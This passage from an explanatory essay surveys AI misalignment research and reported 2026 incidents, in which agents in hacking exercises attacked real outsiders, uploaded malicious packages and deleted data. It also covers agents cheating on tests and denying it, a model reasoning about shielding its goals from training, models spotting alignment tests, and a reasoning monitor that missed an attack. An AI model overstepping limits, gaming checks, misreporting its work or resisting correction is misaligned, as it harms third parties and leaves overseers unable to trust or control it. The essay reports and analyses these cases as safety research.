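Dung expects advanced systems to understand that they are neural networks, how developers trained them, and what those developers want and believe. Researchers call this situational awareness. Training would tend to produce it, because such knowledge helps a system earn rewards. For example, a chatbot that can tell which falsehoods its raters believe can get higher ratings by repeating them. A system with the wrong goal could use the same knowledge to predict what behaviour would get it retrained, and avoid that behaviour until it was strong enough for the treacherous turn. COMPAS has no information about the people who audit it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot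 was a little closer, because it recognised the users who would reward harmful advice, but it had not learned about the developers who might retrain it.

Developers usually improve a system by trial and error, which works only if they can correct it after it fails. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. If developers can repair every failure, they can expect about one failure in ten systems, and they can learn from it. If a single failure would leave people unable to correct anything, their chance of getting through all ten without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

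Present-day harms can also be permanent. A defendant can't get back a year spent in jail, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm didn't undo its effects. But people can still correct the systems involved. The court can treat the next defendant better, and X can change its algorithm.

The absence of a human wrongdoer is a weaker reason for separating the problems, because bias often has no wrongdoer either. The designers of the hospital program that favoured White patients may have meant no harm. Dung contrasts misaligned AI with aircraft and bombs, which do harm through accidents, which are usually limited in time and space, or through misuse, which requires a person. A superhuman system would be new in that it could continue after everyone wanted it to stop.

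### Dung's argument from present systems to future ones

Dung argues that today's failures give us reason to expect worse ones. His evidence comes from the CoastRunners boat and from ChatGPT's false or offensive answers. OpenAI didn't predict that the boat would go in circles. It knew that ChatGPT might give bad answers and used human ratings to discourage them, but the problem persisted even though the company had strong commercial reasons to fix it. The two systems were trained very differently, so Dung doubts that one faulty method was to blame. He concludes that some misalignment is the default result of machine learning, and that preventing it often takes a long process of trial and error.

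He then considers more capable systems. Larger networks are harder to predict, and their misalignment can be harder to notice. If the targets in CoastRunners had been elsewhere, the highest-scoring route might have included finishing the race slowly. OpenAI might then have mistaken a wrong goal for poor driving.

More capable systems are also better at reward hacking, and important tasks can rarely be scored perfectly. An army wants to win a war, but it also wants to protect its soldiers, spare civilians and respect human rights. It would probably have to train a system on proxies for some of these aims. Dung expects a superintelligence to find every possible way to exploit such proxies. If it could also prevent people from changing its goals, they could no longer align it by trial and error. He therefore expects more capable systems to be harder to align and to do more harm when they are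 misaligned.

Dung's two cases are a small sample, and he chose them because something had gone wrong. He also accepts that greater capability can help. ChatGPT gave answers that its raters would have marked down, so a model that learned more from its ratings would give fewer such answers. Later evidence partly supports this, since OpenAI's models became less explicitly biased but kept their implicit biases. A more capable model may get better at avoiding only the faults that raters can see.

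A second reason for optimism is that misaligned products are less useful. Few people would buy a self-driving car that gave their safety much less weight than they would, and ChatGPT would have more commercial uses if it were more reliably truthful. Companies respond to such incentives, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

But a company can respond only to faults that it or its customers notice, and some faults make a product more appealing. Users liked the flattering GPT-4o at first. Dung adds that a system hiding the wrong goal would try to seem as useful as possible so that people would use it, which would give the company a commercial incentive to release it. He also notes that the danger may begin during training, before any customer can refuse the product.

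### Weak models as stand-ins for human overseers

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a system that exceeds them at everything, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the people to supervise a larger one. They trained the small model on a task with the correct answers, then used it to label new examples, many of them wrongly. They fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do.

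They measured how much of the gap between the two models this weak supervision recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here, "student" is the large model's score after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is its score after learning from the correct answers. If the supervisor score is 60%, the student score is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the large model has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

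Student models almost always did better than the supervisors whose labels they were trained on. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model has already learned a lot about the task in pre-training, so it only needs the labels to identify which task to do. Larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

The amount recovered varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is worrying because developers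 use such predictions to align chatbots.

Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which each model supervised a slightly larger one. It helped with chess but made little difference to the language questions and none to predicting people's preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports better results from a chain in which a small network predicts which of the supervisor's labels are correct and the student learns only from those. The gains grew from one student to the next.

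When the student and supervisor models were very different in size, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later evidence that adding more labelled examples can eventually erase the benefit of having a stronger student.

The experiment may make supervision look easier than it will be. The large models had probably seen similar questions, with human answers, in their pre-training text, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied a small model's mistakes. And the large models had no reason to mislead their supervisors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weak supervisor can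 bring out what a stronger model knows when that model is trying to hide it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI to improve these methods. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best method did well on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

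The best result didn't carry over to a large commercial model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that one of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of what the model already knew. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

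Some of the agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic detected the cheating and disqualified the entries. It warns that future agents might produce an "alien science" that people can't check.

The researchers could check the results here because they had the correct answers, which they also needed to calculate how much of the gap a student had recovered. On a task that no person can judge, they wouldn't have those answers and couldn't measure the gap. Developers would have to test a method on easier tasks and then trust it on harder ones.

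### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this focus on supervising superhuman minds is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that we should worry about a system's power (its ability to change its surroundings) instead of its intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they argue that a capable system gains power only if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking power, and they think people can prevent both.

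Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In an earlier survey of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether they will reoffend, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals adopted a newer tool for predicting sepsis, it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures make institutions cautious, which gives people time to develop controls.

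Many of these controls come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would never put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a system could behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Defenders can use AI too, and they can examine the internals of a system they suspect.

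They also expect companies that release unsafe AI to lose out in the market. Cruise, for example, lost its licence after putting self-driving cars on the road too aggressively, and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. But they acknowledge that this didn't work for social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Harm from a system that hid its misalignment would also be harder to attribute than a public car crash.

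In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often when their hospitals had not formally adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that many people use AI only occasionally. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. This limited use is a good reason to doubt claims about the wider economy, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it and are the users the AI Futures Project worries about most.

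The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while systems are close to human ability, but doubts they would stop a much more capable opponent. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, which is why spy services also worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support, because an ordinary control would have stopped it, but one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to apply that control properly.

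Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until they took better measurements. The AI Futures Project replies that some people in early March 2020 thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about, and that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it doesn't exist. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

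The two sides later found they agreed on more than they had expected. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies soon built systems that could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. They still disagree about whether that will happen soon and whether controls other than alignment would work on such systems.

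One of their shared forecasts already looks too cautious. They thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the essay appeared. A mathematical discovery doesn't show that AI will spread quickly through hospitals or factories, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument still stands. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan maintained that their framework is correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

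### Whether many systems could check one another

Another hope is that people won't have to oversee a superhuman system alone. Narayanan and Kapoor mention having simpler, more reliable AI systems watch more capable ones. Eric Drexler has long argued for many specialised systems, some of which check the work of others, instead of a single general agent.

The benefit of adding checkers depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each one misses 10% of harmful actions. If three checkers make mistakes independently, all three will miss only one harmful action in a thousand. If all three miss the same 10%, adding more checkers with the same blind spot won't help.

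Real systems aren't fully independent of each other. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made different companies' hiring models decide more alike. OpenAI's agents even coordinated their attack at Hugging Face instead of stopping one another. Developers could use checkers with different training and prevent them from communicating, which should help. But someone still has to decide what to do when the checkers disagree, and that person may not understand the work being checked.

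A balance of power among many AI systems would protect people only if it served human interests. It could stop any one system from taking over the world and still leave people with very little say.

### Losing control without a revolt

Paul Christiano described how this might happen in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He imagined AI making society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces would reduce reported crime, and companies would raise profits. At first these measures would track what people want. Later, police might find it easier to suppress complaints than to prevent crime, and companies might increase profits by manipulating their customers. People would sense that something was wrong, but AI would also help produce the figures and advice they used to understand it, and their own reasoning would gradually lose its influence over events.

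This is the danger from proxies in social media feeds, extended to a whole society. No system needs to revolt, and at first people could still switch off any one of them. In the second part of Christiano's essay, some systems learn to seek influence for themselves and behave well until a crisis such as a war gives them an opening. This is much closer to Bostrom's argument. A society that had already stopped understanding its institutions would be less able to prevent such a takeover.

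Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another route, gradual disempowerment, in 2025. As Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, incentives could pull the economy, culture and governments away from what people want, until people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes. For example, a government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came from automated companies, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked.

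Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. If automated trading disrupted the food supply, people might be unable to feed themselves even though no machine controlled the food. Chin and colleagues think AI far below superintelligence could cause losses like this. Their definition is useful because it directs attention to what people need, but people lost control of their food supply in famines long before computers, so the definition is too broad to isolate what is distinctive about AI.

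The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" risks, such as an open takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. For instance, misinformation might make people distrust health officials while cyberattacks weaken hospitals. Neither would be catastrophic by itself, but together they could leave society unable to recover from a pandemic.

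Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in harms that build up, but they think these are unlikely to threaten human survival. They also focus less on attackers and more on companies' ordinary pursuit of profit. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience helps with diffuse harms as well as sudden catastrophes. There is little direct evidence about how far such harms could go. Societies have often let a problem grow for decades and then corrected it, as many did with air pollution. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would be harder to reverse, because people would be losing the economic and political influence they used to make such corrections.

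These scenarios make the boundary between present-day harms and loss of control less clear, since the first could lead to the second, but bias and manipulation are still different problems from superhuman misalignment. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would become safe if developers could give it the right one. Gradual disempowerment could continue even if every system served its owner perfectly, because the owners would still be competing. It is therefore better to treat it as a third problem. Solving it would require people to change the incentives of companies and governments while those institutions still depended on people.

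It may also be hard to say when control has been lost. Suppose a city lets software run its water supply and, over twenty years, the engineers who could run it by hand retire. The software never resists being switched off, but eventually nobody can switch it off without cutting off the water.

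## What systems of 2025 and 2026 have done

In 2026 some AI agents did things their operators had forbidden, which the water software never does. While trying to finish tasks, they attacked the accounts and computers of strangers, and some continued after seeing good evidence that their targets were real. Bostrom and Russell had expected machines more capable than people to act this way, but it is harder to establish whether the agents did so for the reasons the two gave.

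### What AI does better than people, and what it doesn't

AI now beats the best people at some kinds of mathematics. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem and settled the decades-old question of how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. In July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

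Models are still worse than people at much ordinary professional work. In November the research group Epoch AI published results for six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A month earlier, Epoch AI had reported on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Language models are also unreliable at controlling robots. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

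As far as anyone knows, no existing system could defeat a determined human attempt to correct it, so none is an example of superhuman misalignment. But existing systems can do some of the things that superhuman misalignment would involve, such as deceiving people or ignoring limits people have set.

### Four possible explanations

An agent that does something forbidden may be reckless, pursuing its assigned task and disregarding the damage. It may be imitating text, since a language model trained on many stories about hostile machines can easily write another. It may be reward hacking, or it may have a goal that nobody assigned.

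These explanations predict different behavior. A reckless agent should do only what helps with its task. Imitation should depend heavily on the wording and on what the model has just read or written. A reward hacker should cheat only where cheating scores well. A system with a goal of its own should pursue it across many unrelated tasks, sometimes at the expense of the assigned task. More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. For example, training that rewards cheating might also make an agent reckless.

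### Hostile answers after training on bad code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a result they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time. None of the fine-tuning examples were about AI and people, and the original GPT-4o didn't answer this way.

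A control experiment suggests why it happened. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but had users in the training data request it for a computer security class. This copy remained well behaved, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The first copy had learned to write as an assistant that secretly harms the person it is helping, and its pre-training text contained many characters who would do that and also say hateful things.

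Imitation explains this case best. A model that gives a hostile answer to one question in five isn't reliably bringing about any particular outcome, and it gained nothing by answering. But imitation can still be harmful, because an agent acts by writing text, including commands that a computer carries out. An agent that imitated a malicious character could do what that character would do.

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident, though they are unlikely to train a product on secretly insecure code. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If this is common, a small fault in a reward could affect a model's behaviour well beyond the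 task the reward was meant to score.

### An attack on a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how good new models are at hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests are deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In July 2026 AISI gave agents capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network and retrieving protected data. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems.

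Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 19, out of 43 runs. In the worst case, it chose a supply-chain attack, tampering with software in the hope that the real target would install it. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service, AISI said it had never before seen unprompted "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person.

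During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's own inquiry, tested whether a simple mistake could explain what the model did. On a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about its situation.

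With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials.

These results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 failed for lack of ability. An explicit prohibition brought out the right behaviour in 22 of 25 trials, so the case passes Dung's prompting test. Mythos 5 could also tell right from wrong in this situation when asked, but it didn't apply that judgement while working on the task. Five other models showed a similar gap, although for some of them it almost disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would harm a real person.

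Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a general weakness at reasoning doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Of the four explanations, recklessness fits this best, because everything Mythos 5 did was a way of getting the flag and nothing suggests that it sought access to the maintainer's project for any other purpose.

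Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was isolated by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and examined the reasons the models gave when they stopped short. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic's models, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
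|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because attacking would have been wrong or outside the task. That is more reassuring, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are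 better aligned or better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would pass in the same way as the system in Bostrom's treacherous turn, even if it had no plan to misbehave later.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three occasions when a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September the company added a fourth and published a longer assessment. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

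The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for software written in Python. Fifteen outside computers installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had a similar name to the fictional one in the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
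- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it had tried to abandon the task and found that it couldn't.

At first Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet was a simulation. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. It now describes two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

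The evidence for bias is clearest in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, without its context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but not noticeably less likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that it was affecting the live internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its planned route.

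A further experiment suggests that an agent's recent actions make it more likely to continue in the same way. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that everything outside the exercise was off limits, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. In a related AISI test, models took over work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Imitation may contribute to the recklessness, since language models are trained to continue text in a fitting way, and a model that has just written twenty steps of an attack tends to write the next one.

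Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide their actions, and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was told that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The difference is small, but it suggests that what a model discloses may depend on whether it expects its overseers to read its answers.

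The two investigations disagree slightly about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found biased reasoning in it but no increase as training went on. It couldn't identify a single root cause, but found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the bias.

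Whatever the cause, the bias made the model harder to oversee. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other safeguards, which were off during the exercises, would have caught it. GPT-4o's flattery had a similar effect on the people who rated it. There is no evidence in either case that the model was trying to fool its overseers.

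### How often agents cheat

These incidents were rare and happened in hacking exercises. Cheating on ordinary tasks is much more common, at least for some models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

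OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models are both recent, yet their rates differ greatly, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training capable agents.

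Gray Swan classifies this test as loss of control, which is a broad use of the term for a deleted file. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument for this classification, which is that such a model may also cheat when more is at stake. The Anthropic study from August and the Hugging Face break-in give this argument some support, but the tracker measures only the low-stakes cases.

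Cheating is common in hacking tests too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes weren't genuine. A typical method was to look up a published solution. Adding detailed prohibitions and a warning that cheaters would fail cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. AISI also tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all of them cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

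Reward hacking explains most of this. The agents pursued whatever the scoring measured, and many stopped when someone told them they would lose the score if they cheated. A few cases look more like recklessness. The agent that deleted the other team's file did free up space, as its task required, but ignored the harm to everyone else. The denials are more worrying than the cheating because people rely on honest answers to find out what an agent did. But a denial may just be the reply that training has made most likely after an accusation.

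### A model that considers its own training

None of the cases so far required a goal that nobody had assigned. The closest is in an October 2026 report by the safety lab Apollo Research on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. During training, the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

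Bostrom listed keeping one's final goal unchanged among the instrumental goals that many systems would share. GLM-5.3's reasoning resembles this. Recklessness and reward hacking don't explain it well, because thinking about future models doesn't help a system finish a task or raise its score. Imitation is a serious possibility, however, because language models learn from published text, and researchers have written a great deal about models that protect their goals from training.

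The model also reasoned this way only occasionally, and the goals it reasoned about were ones it attributed to its developers. The evidence would be stronger if a model consistently gave up reward to protect a particular goal across many kinds of training task. Even then, researchers would want to check that this behavior persisted after they removed discussions of the subject from the model's training text.

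### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can point out that nearly all of this happened in artificial situations. Agents in the hacking exercises were told to break into computers, and designers of such exercises do invent fictional employees and companies, so a model that takes a stranger for one of these characters may be making a natural mistake. In AISI's case, the model had described the maintainer as a "persona" in its own summaries, which would have made it more likely to treat the attack as legitimate in later steps.

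To allow for this, AISI replaced such words with neutral ones before its experiments, but Mythos 5 still continued the attack. The objection is stronger against the later tests, which were simulations, so a model that said its surroundings were fake was right. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) nevertheless reports that the model attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

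The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, while in AISI's exercises they tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. These figures describe behavior in particular tests and don't measure how likely a model is to attack someone in ordinary use.

Another objection is that people were at fault. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI (2026) agrees that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves.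 Still, monitoring would only have stopped the attacks sooner, without removing the models' tendency to attack. That tendency matters if companies use the same models for long tasks without supervision.

A last complaint is that researchers talk too loosely about what models intend. The term "motivated reasoning" suggests a person who would rather not know the truth. A model's written reasoning is also text it generates, and may not describe what produced its next action. Anthropic's correction of its July account shows that this can easily mislead even a model's own developer.

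The best experiments don't require us to decide whether a model believes or intends anything. Researchers changed one fact given to the model and counted what it did next. If a model attacks just as often after being told that its target is a real person, that information isn't restraining it. These experiments don't support the stronger claim that the models have secret aims of their own.

### Two surveys of the evidence

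The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, appeared in February, before anyone had disclosed the hacking incidents. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI ability, and sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Manipulation falls into two of these categories, with influence campaigns under malicious use and the risk that people lose their autonomy under systemic risks. The 2025 edition also covered bias and privacy, which the new one leaves to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel. This division of labour doesn't imply that bias and loss of control, which the report still covers, have different causes.

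Bengio and colleagues found the evidence insufficient to predict loss of control. They describe a general dilemma for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

Some of the report's account of AI's abilities is already out of date. It says agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours. The report also describes gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions, where AI has since achieved full marks.

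Its warnings about testing have held up better. It noted that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as it found in Mythos 5. The incidents show that some agents will ignore limits to finish a task, but that is far from enough to know whether a future system would try to prevent people from ever stopping it, so they don't overturn the finding about prediction.

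In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property, covered all of it, and produced a result that would apply outside the experiment. They classed a study as "speculative" if it failed badly on any of these criteria, however striking its result.

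Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of loss of control. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though they caution that some of it may be pattern matching brought on by artificial prompts. They also rated reward hacking weakly plausible. For autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers, the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, because the study with the best methods pointed that way. Two other studies found signs of it but couldn't rule out that the models had memorised facts about themselves.

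The review came out in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025. Its conclusion about situational awareness now looks doubtful, because newer models often suspected that AISI was testing their alignment. They had to infer this from the situation in front of them, and memorised facts alone would hardly have been enough.

Uuk and colleagues also cite a severity scale by Stix and colleagues. It runs from "deviation", where the harm is limited and people can easily interrupt it, to "strict" loss of control, where the harm is severe and hard to interrupt. On this scale, Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer was a deviation, since one person read the code and rejected it.

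The most common weakness in the 19 studies was that their results might not apply outside the laboratory, and none rated highly on this point. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to fix this for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test would itself be irresponsible. No ethics board would have approved an experiment in which an agent deceives an unsuspecting programmer, but AISI's exercise produced evidence of such deception by accident. The agent deceived the programmer in order to carry out an assigned task, and researchers still have only laboratory tests of self-preservation.

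## Whether work on one problem helps or harms the other

Researchers who test models for self-preservation and researchers who measure bias in hiring programs sometimes compete for the same grants, and legislators have limited time for either subject. Technical work on one problem can also affect the other. A change that makes a chatbot more truthful or less offensive might make a later system easier or harder to control.

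### Whether to keep alignment apart from its everyday uses

In a 2022 post, Paul Christiano argued that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. By alignment he meant intent alignment, which leaves open what designers ought to want. If researchers achieved it, one company could sell a chatbot that avoids politics and another could sell one that argues about politics all day. But companies had begun to use alignment methods to make their chatbots "extremely conservative and inoffensive". Christiano feared that people frustrated by these products would turn against work on alignment itself, which he hoped would help prevent human extinction.

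One reader replied that the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator on data without sexual images, and the reader knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train models independently. Other readers thought Christiano's title was misleading because he also wrote that researchers can learn from testing alignment methods on today's systems.

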